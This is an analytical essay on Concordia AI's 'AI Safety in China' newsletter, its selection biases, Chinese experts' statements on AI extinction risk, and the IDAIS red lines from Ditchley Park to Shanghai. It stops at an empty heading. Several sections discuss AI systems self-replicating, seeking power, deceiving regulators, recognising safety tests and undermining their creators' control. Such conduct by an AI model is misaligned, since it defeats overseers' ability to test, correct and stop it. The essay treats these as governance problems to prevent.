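# Concordia AI's newsletter "AI Safety in China" and what Chinese experts say about AI risk

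## The newsletter, its publisher and how it reports a statement

*AI Safety in China* is an English-language newsletter that covers what Chinese officials, companies and researchers say and do about the dangers of advanced AI. Concordia AI (安远AI), an organisation in Beijing, has published it since 2023. Much of its material comes from speeches, draft standards and journal essays in Chinese, so the newsletter's summary may be the only version available to readers who don't know the language. How far they can rely on it depends on who writes it, what the writers look for, and whether they separate their report of a statement from their interpretation of it.

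Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* opens by describing its publisher as a "social enterprise" that gives advice on AI safety and governance, supports AI safety communities in China and promotes international cooperation. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government site. Older material may call the group "Concordia Consulting", the name used in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

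The first issue's only statement about funding is that Concordia is "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". This rules out state and party funding but doesn't name any funder. The term "social enterprise" describes a purpose, not a source of income, so it is unclear how much of Concordia's money comes from donations, paid advice or other sources.

### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so the models it covers change from year to year. Concordia AI said in a spring 2024 report that it shared its focus on "frontier AI risks" with the British government's November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

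Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In misuse, someone still controls the system and uses it to do harm. Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans, while "existential risk" also includes permanent ruin short of extinction. Much of the confusion about what Chinese experts believe comes from treating these claims as the same. For example, an executive who warns about losing control of AI is not necessarily saying that everyone may die.

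The fourth term, *anquan* (安全), is Chinese for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them or give both. Sometimes they give both. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, from November 2023, calls a new industry body a "safety/security governance committee", and *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of another translation newsletter, ChinAI, treats the title of a think tank's report the same way. Choosing one word can mislead. In October 2023 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft known in English as "basic security requirements" for generative AI. In September 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the same committee published an "AI Safety Governance Framework". Both Chinese titles use *anquan*, but the draft was about content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination and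 breaches of commercial rules, whereas the framework also covers loss of human control. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of censorship, hacking or machines that nobody can stop, and readers can tell which only from the context.

### From fortnightly newsletter to signed briefs

Concordia said in issue 1 that the newsletter's purpose was to cover China's role in reducing AI risks, "particularly extreme risks from frontier AI models". The issue covered the previous three months, and the latest event in it dates from 15 August 2023. Concordia planned to publish about every two weeks.

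The newsletter fell behind its fortnightly schedule that autumn. Issue 4 was late because the staff had been finishing a long report, and issue 19, of 2 April 2025, was late because they had been busy with the AI summit in Paris and other research. Nineteen issues in under twenty months is roughly one a month, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) set as the new goal. The newsletter had over 1,000 subscribers by then, by Concordia AI's own count. It missed the monthly goal too, with only six more issues in the ten months to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* on 2 February 2026. Issues came out roughly fortnightly again only in autumn 2026, on 10 and 23 September and 15 and 29 October.

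Issue 1 ended with "Written by Concordia AI", but the 2026 issues mostly carry the names of Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad. Since number 28, each title has begun with "Brief" and a headline that gives the main finding. In late November 2026, the newest issue on the front page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was Brief #31, of 29 October, on China's new export controls for AI. Between issues, Concordia also publishes longer analyses in a looser form, such as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

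Much of the background comes from two companion products. *State of AI Safety in China* is a report with editions in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and *Chinese Perspectives on AI* is a website of translated writings by Chinese thinkers.

The standing sections cover international governance, domestic governance and technical research. By issue 4 the newsletter also had a section called "Expert views on AI Risks". Counting its entries would greatly overstate the number of expert warnings, because the section also carries other material. In issue 4 its only item was an article by four Chinese scholars and foreign co-authors that raised possible human extinction. In issue 19 it contained an essay from a think tank close to the security services, some commentaries on TC260's framework, and two essays by company researchers defending open-source AI. In Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors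 and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it contained a draft AI law by legal scholars in Nanjing.

### One item taken apart: Robin Li's speech

Most items have three parts. "Background" identifies the speaker and the occasion. The middle part, headed "Content", "Key points" or "The speech", summarises the text, often with links to the Chinese original and an English version so that readers can check the summary. In "Implications", the writers give their own interpretation, which readers have to judge by its reasoning.

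Issue 1 covers "Large Models are Changing the World", a speech that Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 26 May 2023. According to Concordia, he talked mostly about the benefits of large models, but he also mentioned developments that could harm humanity and called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. To do this, he wanted the countries with advanced AI to cooperate and agree on rules in the spirit of a "community of common destiny for humankind", a foreign policy slogan of Xi Jinping. He also gave a competitive reason for helping to write the rules, saying that whoever wants influence must first get to the card table.

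The newsletter's writers added their own commentary to Li's remarks. They wrote that, "to our knowledge", no head of a major Chinese technology company had previously spoken in public about loss of control. Under "Implications", they suggested that the remarks could signal that Baidu was open to talks with foreign developers about cooperation on AI safety. They added that Baidu, which had one of the best Chinese language models at the time, set trends in the industry.

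The summary seems careful, but the inference is weak. Li addressed countries and asked for rules between them, but on this account he did not propose that companies talk to each other. The slogan is little evidence of his views on AI, since Xi had sent the forum a congratulatory letter and an executive speaking there had good reason to echo him. The remarks are compatible with an interest in discussing safety with a foreign lab but don't point to it in particular, so "could signal" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

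Later events are weak evidence of whether Baidu wanted to talk abroad. Concordia's list of some of the Chinese organisations at the Bletchley summit five months later included Alibaba and Tencent but not Baidu, though Concordia did not say the list was complete. Baidu and sixteen other Chinese firms endorsed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. A Chinese industry alliance had launched the commitments, so the endorsement is better evidence that Baidu was willing to make promises at home than that it wanted to talk abroad.

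How the newsletter summarizes Robin Li's remark matters more than the inference. The body of the item presents the remark as one part of a speech about the benefits of AI. The heading, "Chinese tech CEO cautions against losing control to advanced AI", leaves out the benefits, as do the key takeaways at the top of the issue. The wording is accurate, but a hurried reader will still think Li is considerably more worried than he was in the speech.

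### A search for extreme risks

The same thing happens on a larger scale when Concordia's staff choose items. They look for attention to extreme risks, so one sentence on loss of control can get a speech included, and speeches without one are much less likely to appear. If forty prominent people in China mentioned loss of control in some year, the newsletter could look the same whether they were half of everyone who spoke about AI or one in a thousand.

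So the newsletter cannot show how common concern about AI risk is, but it can show who voices it and when, and sometimes how a person's or institution's language changes. That is enough for some arguments. For example, one well-documented warning from a senior Chinese scientist refutes the claim that none of them worry.

The newsletter does not show how safety ranks against China's other priorities. In a history of China's AI safety network, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced interest in safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s and described it as a possible policy priority that came second to economic growth. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. Concern about risk also does not imply support for slowing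 down. When heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

A search for extreme risks can also miss other worries. In the same month, a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the leading Chinese AI company DeepSeek, went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expected AI to match his own programming skill within a year. He feared a future in which a few companies hold most resources and keep the best AI for a tiny minority, and he specifically did not want Anthropic to be in control. The translated passages do not present people losing control of AI as the danger. Concordia's coverage has widened somewhat since 2023. The spring 2026 issue led with rules on AI companions for minors, and Brief #31 covered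 AI's effect on employment.

### Reporter and participant

Concordia also takes part in the events that it reports. Tse attended the Bletchley summit and handed out the first *State of AI Safety in China* report there, and issue 4 covers both the summit and his attendance. The same issue presents a survey of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Three of the survey's co-authors, including Tse, were Concordia staff. In December 2023 Concordia chaired a forum on frontier AI safety and then published an account of it. In *AI Safety in China #5*, Concordia uses "we" when giving policy advice on what the United States and China should discuss.

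These ties have grown closer. Concordia wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Chinese AI*. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new working group on AI safety at TC260, which belongs to the state's standards administration, and Concordia itself joined the group in spring 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Membership is neither funding nor control, but the 2023 sentence about having no government affiliation is now incomplete without it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Tse and Zhou on the steering committee for an international report on AI safety, along with Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, three of the scholars whose warnings the newsletter has covered most prominently.

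In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI in San Francisco and briefed employees, including technical staff, on China's approach to AI safety. Politico broke the story on 18 November, and *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised it. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said the American researchers were especially curious whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. The newsletter has covered the second question since 2023. Concordia promotes cooperation, and there would be little to cooperate on if nobody in China were worried about the risks, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese companies and researchers take them seriously.

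Issue 19 covers a Paris event at which Yao, a Turing Award winner, spoke of growing technical AI safety teams in China. In a later section on its own recent work, Concordia says that Yao cited its reports when he described the increase in Chinese safety research. His remark is therefore not independent support for Concordia's findings.

The newsletter itself discloses most of these connections, which counts in Concordia's favour. Its writers also report plenty that an advocate would rather leave out, which they would be unlikely to do if they were inventing Chinese concern or hiding the lack of it. Issue 19 notes that the government's main annual report had not addressed AI safety, and raises the possibility that company researchers talked of shared accountability to deflect responsibility. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* includes among its key takeaways that a state-affiliated think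 tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concedes that details of China's proposed world AI organisation "remain sparse".

The newsletter's remaining bias is toward optimism. Its writers called a university lab's work on alignment "an encouraging sign" in issue 1 and a ministry's timetable for standards "a promising signal" in issue 19. They hedge nearly everything, but they suggest hopeful interpretations more readily than skeptical ones. For example, they asked whether Robin Li's remark might open a door to foreign labs, but not whether he was just being polite for the occasion.

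## What individual Chinese experts have said about extinction and loss of control

Robin Li mentioned loss of control in a speech mostly about something else. Four academics have repeatedly discussed the dangers of advanced AI since 2023: Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zeng has said outright that AI could wipe out humanity. The other three have put their names to an article that raises the possibility, but their best-known individual remarks are about narrower matters, such as international rules, deception by AI models and research budgets.

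Xue has the closest ties to central government. He is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University, and the Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. According to Concordia AI, he and Zeng both sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance in 2023. Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has since joined a UN advisory body on AI and become dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also sits on an expert committee that Beijing's city government set up in March 2024, with members from Baidu, the model developer Zhipu and leading universities. According to *AI Safety in China #12*, he was the only member who had publicly expressed major concerns about frontier AI risks.

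Yao has scientific authority as the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He returned from the United States to join Tsinghua in 2004, and in July 2026 he chaired the academic conference at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role in the global AI arena* (2026). Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Three of the four work at Tsinghua, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they came from separate institutions.

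### Zeng Yi at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. The British chair invited two outside experts to brief the members: Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, and Zeng. China's ambassador spoke separately for his government. Zeng began by saying that he was giving his "personal view", according to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023).

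Much of the speech was about AI that already existed. Zeng said that these models, including generative ones, process information and seem intelligent but have no real understanding, so people should not trust them to make decisions. He objected to chatbots writing "I think" because, in his view, there is no "I" in them. He wanted humans to control all weapons that use AI and to make the final decision on any use of nuclear weapons. He also opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries, because it might exploit and amplify human weaknesses such as deception and distrust.

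He warned that AI could cause human extinction in the near term or the long term. In the near term, he said, AI could exploit human weaknesses without even knowing what humans, life and death are, and nobody has found a way to protect people from this. In the long term, he saw the danger in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He said humans have given it no "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution may take decades.

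Zeng fears near-term AI partly because he doubts that it is intelligent, since a system with no grasp of death has nothing to hold it back from killing people. The newsletter's summary leaves out this connection. Concordia AI quoted his phrase about extinction, gave only superintelligence as an example, and listed his doubts about current models as a separate opinion. Someone who read the summary alone would think Zeng feared only a much more advanced future system, but he told the Council that near-term AI carried the risk of extinction too.

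The near-term part of Zeng's argument is weaker, because he did not explain how a machine without understanding would get from exploiting human weaknesses to killing everyone. His remark about diplomacy comes closest to an explanation, presumably by way of a war. The long-term part also has a gap, because a machine with no reason to protect people would not necessarily have a reason to harm them.

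*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of extinction from AI, quotes a March 2024 interview with Zeng. In it, he said that a superintelligence would see humans "as humans see ants". People don't need to hate ants to destroy a nest that is in their way. He also mentioned competition with humans for resources, but as something that "many people believe", so it would be wrong to quote it as his own prediction.

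Zeng also told the Council that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He didn't say why this would help, but given his comparison with ants, he may have meant that a superintelligence could learn from humans how the strong treat the weak. The passage also appears in *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the version of the speech that his own institute, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, published. The wording there is slightly stronger than in the UN record, with AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction.

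The speech was Zeng's third public statement on AI risk in four months. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

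Zeng's position has not softened since. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, says he chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts in March 2026 on its planned report about frontier AI risks. The next month, he said on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders that people had no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to rule out catastrophe.

### Xue Lan's bottom lines

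Xue, who studies public policy, discussed which AI risks need international rules in a March 2024 interview with *China Newsweek*, a state-owned magazine. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* summarises the interview. He said that safety is one of the two core elements of AI governance, in particular its "bottom lines", the minimum that everyone must respect. He argued that international rules should start with these bottom lines because countries have obvious common interests in them, such as avoiding a loss of control over AI. Each country could deal with the risks of ordinary use in its own way. His model was civil aviation, where safety rules are global.

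This division is attractive because China and the United States could agree about loss of control without first agreeing about censorship or privacy. The comparison with aviation is less helpful on enforcement. A country can inspect a foreign airliner and refuse to let it land, and investigators can learn from past crashes. But a government may not know what a foreign company's AI model can do until the company releases it, and by then it may be too late to keep it out.

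In the same interview Xue called for a ban on military uses of AI and for preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI) from escaping human control. English speakers usually take AGI to mean a machine that matches people at most mental work, but the Chinese term can have a weaker meaning. A draft AI law that Chinese legal scholars published that month defined AGI as a system with broad abilities that people can apply in several fields, without any comparison to humans. Xue may have intended the stronger meaning, since it better fits a system that could escape human control.

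Concordia's writers thought these were probably Xue's strongest public remarks on AI safety so far. Their summary contains nothing about extinction. In it, Xue supports open-source development and calls for a global mechanism to prevent and control risks. The two are hard to combine because developers cannot recall a model after releasing it for anyone to download.

According to MIRI, Xue said on the Sanders panel in April 2026 that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be. In July he spoke at Concordia AI's safety forum at WAIC. Concordia says the forum's subjects included global governance, models that anyone can download, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

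### Andrew Yao on deception

In June 2023, Yao discussed with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell how to get international cooperation before an arms race over AGI. His language was sharper in June 2025, when he said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," according to a *South China Morning Post* report that MIRI quotes. He also called for attention to "existential risks", a term that can cover outcomes other than extinction.

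Yao gave another reason for concern in an interview a month later. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports him saying that AGI was arriving faster than expected and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Yao is an expert on this subject, having won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will sort any list correctly, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave, so its developers have to rely on testing.

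The two remarks are more worrying together. Tests are useful only if a model behaves the same way afterwards, and a deceptive model might behave well only during tests. Without a proof to rely on, developers could be badly wrong about a model and not know it. Jin does not report Yao making this argument, but it follows from Yao's remarks.

In the same interview, Yao also said that people everywhere could enjoy a better life if safety governance was done well. He attributed to "several experts" the view that humans may struggle to control a smarter AI. That October he went further and signed the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligent systems. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, also lists Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, as a signatory. His signature is perhaps more surprising than Yao's, because his company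 builds large models.

### What a signature shows

The longest argument these experts have endorsed is in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article from October 2023. Its 24 authors included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist who sat on the science ministry's expert committee with Xue. According to Concordia AI, the article argues that future autonomous systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain power in society. Humans might then permanently lose control, and the result could be "the marginalization or even extinction of humanity". The article calls on governments to register frontier systems and test them for dangerous capabilities, and on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethics.

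Someone who signs such an article may not personally hold every opinion in it. The MIRI memo says that Yao, Zeng and Xue have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential of superhuman AI". It quotes remarks from Zeng and Yao that support this, but the only remark it quotes from Xue is the one about fragmented agreements. Xue's name on the 2023 article is better evidence, but it shows only that he was willing to endorse a text in which extinction was the worst of several outcomes.

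In March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists that asked for more than a third of research budgets to go to safety. Zhang Hongjiang is the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, and a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft. In a discussion published by a Chinese media platform about two weeks later, he supported a lower minimum of 10 or 15% for safety and security, because AI could lead to human extinction. He said that makers of nuclear plant equipment spend 95% of their research and development costs on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin had called for a minimum share that, according to Concordia AI, was also below a third.

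A company that spends 900 million yuan a year on AI research and development would have to spend 300 million on safety under the joint texts, but only 90 to 135 million under Zhang Hongjiang's minimum.

The figures don't strictly contradict each other. Someone who wants at least 10% can also welcome a third, and "safety and ethics" may cover more kinds of work than "safety and security". I suspect the audience also mattered, because a former chief executive who wants Chinese companies to listen has good reason to name a share they might accept. Still, a reader who knew only the joint texts would think Zhang Hongjiang was asking companies for two or three times the share he named when speaking for himself.

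A signature is better evidence of a person's views when the text is short. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was a single sentence, so anyone who signed it must have accepted its claim about extinction. The superintelligence letter also made one central demand, so Yao's signature is good evidence that he wanted a pause. Someone who signs an article with two dozen authors and a list of proposals can agree with its general direction and still dislike some of the numbers.

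The same caution applies to the joint statement that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed in 2026. Both were in London that April for another meeting of Chinese and Western scientists. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, is mainly about people using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, but it also lists loss of control among future risks. The two men may now worry more about misuse, or misuse may only have been the subject of the meeting.

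### Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo

Huang Tiejun, the chairman of BAAI, was already writing in 2015 about machines that might surpass the human brain, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Logogram's essay on three Chinese researchers. He was hopeful then, though he admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Zeng. That June he told a conference in Beijing that people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

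By mid-2025 Huang was arguing for faster work on defences rather than slower work on AI. Asked in an interview whether progress in capabilities and progress in safety were at odds, he replied that one should not blunt a spear for being too sharp but build stronger shields. In the same interview he credited the pause letter with delaying GPT-5, which Logogram finds implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Huang has also called for putting as much into dealing with risks as into development, though he doubted that this would happen. Logogram notes that his own institute, BAAI, has not been a major producer of safety research.

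Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, has focused more on the failures of existing systems. Even before ChatGPT, he called the unreliability of AI an immediate worry rather than a long-term one, citing biased algorithms and fraud using faked video and audio. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

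In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while they were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks that behave unpredictably, which people could still switch off. He has also warned that humans will lose control of machines that become more intelligent than they are, and said that such machines need restrictions. But he thinks some loss of control is unavoidable, because intelligence requires freedom and initiative, which a completely obedient machine would lack.

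## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Beijing red lines

The March 2024 statement that called for a third of research budgets came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the non-profit research group FAR.AI, organises the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far: near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026. Each produced a joint statement.

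### Red lines before there was a list

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Nineteen people signed the meeting's statement, which appears in English and Chinese in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Only four of them worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang. The signatories believed AI may pose an existential risk "in the coming decades", and they asked governments to make developers register powerful models and submit to independent audits.

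They also wanted red lines, though they didn't name any. If an AI system crossed one, its operators would have to immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. A company could do this with a model that runs only on its own servers, but not with one whose weights are public.

The English and Chinese versions differ in a way that matters for enforcement. Under the English version, developers should demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their most advanced models will not cross the lines, while under the Chinese version they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval (批准), which sounds much more like a licence. Concordia AI noted at the time that China already had registration and security reviews for algorithms, though not for frontier risks, so the idea was probably more familiar to Chinese officials than to American ones.

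### The five lines

The second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, supplied the list. The Safe AI Forum held it in Beijing together with BAAI, the research institute that Huang Tiejun chairs. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines five lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
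- Power seeking: it should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: it should not "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design such weapons as nuclear bombs or engineered plagues. Breaches of the treaties against biological and chemical weapons fall under the same line.
- Cyberattacks: it should not have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
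- Deception: it should not have the ability to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories called the list incomplete and promised to build on it at later meetings.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, so a tester could in principle check for them before a system is released. The line on power seeking forbids a behavior, and a test can only suggest whether a system will behave that way later. The word "unduly" also leaves open how much power is too much. An AI agent that rents extra computing time to finish a job has increased its power a little, and most people probably wouldn't mind.

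To enforce the lines, the signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that officials would know what existed in their country and could stop dangerous models from spreading. Researchers would develop tests for the lines before there was a serious risk of a system crossing them, and Chinese and Western researchers would build ties through visiting posts and conferences. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through experiments, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", although such proofs are not yet possible for large language models.

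Under the statement, a country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met global standards. Concordia AI left this condition and the burden of proof out of the newsletter's summary. Both demands could cost companies a lot, so the summary makes the statement seem milder than it is. But the summary overstates the funding demand, changing "at least one third" of research budgets to "over one-third". The statement is milder than its predecessor in one respect, because it has no equivalent of the immediate shutdown that the Ditchley Park signatories wanted.

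Twenty-four people signed, 13 of them from organisations in China. They included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and two people from large AI developers: Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Concordia pointed out that neither man had previously expressed major concerns about frontier AI, and that the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete measures. Concordia also said that the signatories included British government officials, but the organisers' list does not identify anyone as one.

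On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the model developer 01.AI. According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The announcement doesn't name or quote any of them. Officials who agree to meet several Turing Award winners are unlikely to criticise their work, so this is weak evidence that anyone in government planned to act on the red lines.

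### When help with research becomes self-improvement

In March 2024 the red line on self-improvement was mostly about future systems. Models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, so the line has become very hard to apply.

Some cases are still easy to judge. A researcher who asks a model to speed up a training program, reads the result and uses it has given both approval and assistance. A model that secretly copies itself to an outside server and starts training a better version has plainly crossed the line. But suppose a research director approves a goal on Monday, several thousand AI agents design and run the experiments, and on Friday the director signs off on a better model without being able to follow how the agents made it. The director gave explicit approval, but it's doubtful whether there was any human assistance, and the signatories asked for both.

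The wording also forbids an ability rather than an act. Read strictly, it prohibits a model that could build its equal without help, even if the developer always asks a person first. A looser reading is that a model isn't "able" to do this if it can't access the computers it would need, so a developer could comply by using passwords and permissions. Laboratories will presumably prefer the looser reading, which the statement doesn't rule out.

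Approval alone is a poor test, because a company can always find someone to give it. A usable line would have to specify what people must still do themselves, such as having a researcher who understands each major change check it, and someone outside the company would have to verify that this was done. There was still no common threshold in September 2026, when AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely. Its signatories objected that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and asked for a shared limit with independent verification.

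### What counts as deception, and who would measure it

The red line on deception concerns only what designers and regulators believe about the other four dangers, such as whether a model can help to design a weapon. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund doesn't cross it. A single false answer isn't enough either, because the definition includes the word "consistently". But the definition doesn't require intent. A model that does badly on a test because the test is poor could leave regulators with a false idea of its abilities. The definition arguably covers this case, though few people would call it deception.

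The bigger problem is measuring deception, because a model that deceives well can pass the same tests as an honest one. If testers miss deception, they can't trust their results on the other four lines either. Models are already learning to tell safety tests from real use, according to Fattahi's (2026) summary of an international scientific report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Testers can look for inconsistency, for example by giving a model the same task twice and mentioning on only one attempt that a high score will lead to restrictions. But this works only until the model recognises that it is being tested.

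The Beijing signatories left it to developers to prove that their models were safe. Developers know their models best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result and are among the people a model might be deceiving. A regulator is more independent but may not have enough access to learn much about the models.

### Venice: safety cases and outside auditors

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about how to enforce the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and makes three proposals.

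The most detailed proposal is a safety assurance framework. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Outside auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims, and monitoring would continue after release. This is a better answer to who measures deception than the one from Beijing, although the auditors would still depend partly on tests that a model may recognise.

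The signatories also proposed emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would meet in a new international body, set up an incident reporting system, and agree in advance on tripwires and contingency plans. The remaining proposal was for independent research on verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists. This research would develop ways for one state to check another's claims about its training runs, perhaps through mechanisms in the AI chips. Without such checks, China and the United States would have to trust each other to keep an agreement.

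Gardels's essay *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* gives a slightly different text of the statement. In that version, the research funds would eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development, where the statement itself has only "a significant fraction". Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting. If the essay follows an earlier draft, someone at the Venice meeting may have objected to the figure.

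### Shanghai: behaviour in existing systems

At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the participants wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The newsletter's *Special Edition* (Concordia AI, 2025) contrasted this with the earlier statements, which it said had described risks as largely in the future. That is right about loss of control, but the Ditchley Park signatories had already called misuse by people a near-term risk and warned that users could easily get around existing safety filters.

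The Shanghai signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and "verifiable" red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards. The word "verifiable" is new, and it matters because a red line that only the developer can check is of little use to anyone else. The signatories included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, and Brian Tse of Concordia. The organisers' list also includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The newsletter doesn't name them, though they work closer to Chinese regulation than most of the people it names.

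At the same time, Shanghai AI Lab, a co-host of the meeting, was setting its own red lines. The risk framework it wrote with Concordia has red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including cyberattacks, strategic deception, self-replication and "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". The accompanying technical report evaluates 18 leading models against them. The Venice signatories had proposed something similar, but in this case a laboratory that builds models helped set the thresholds.

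Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and signatory, also met Chinese officials that month, on what was apparently his first visit to China. Before WAIC opened, he met Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and one of the Politburo's 24 members. Yao also attended, as did Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. In the official readouts, Chen talked of "coordinating development with safety" and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Hinton made the strongest statement, that AI "must remain under human control".

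The readouts do not mention any specific risk. Concordia's writers thought it likely that Hinton raised the same issues as in his public WAIC speeches, which were largely about frontier risks such as loss of control. This is plausible, but it would be more useful to know what the officials replied. Because *anquan* is ambiguous, Chen's phrase doesn't show that he had loss of control in mind.

### London: people who misuse AI

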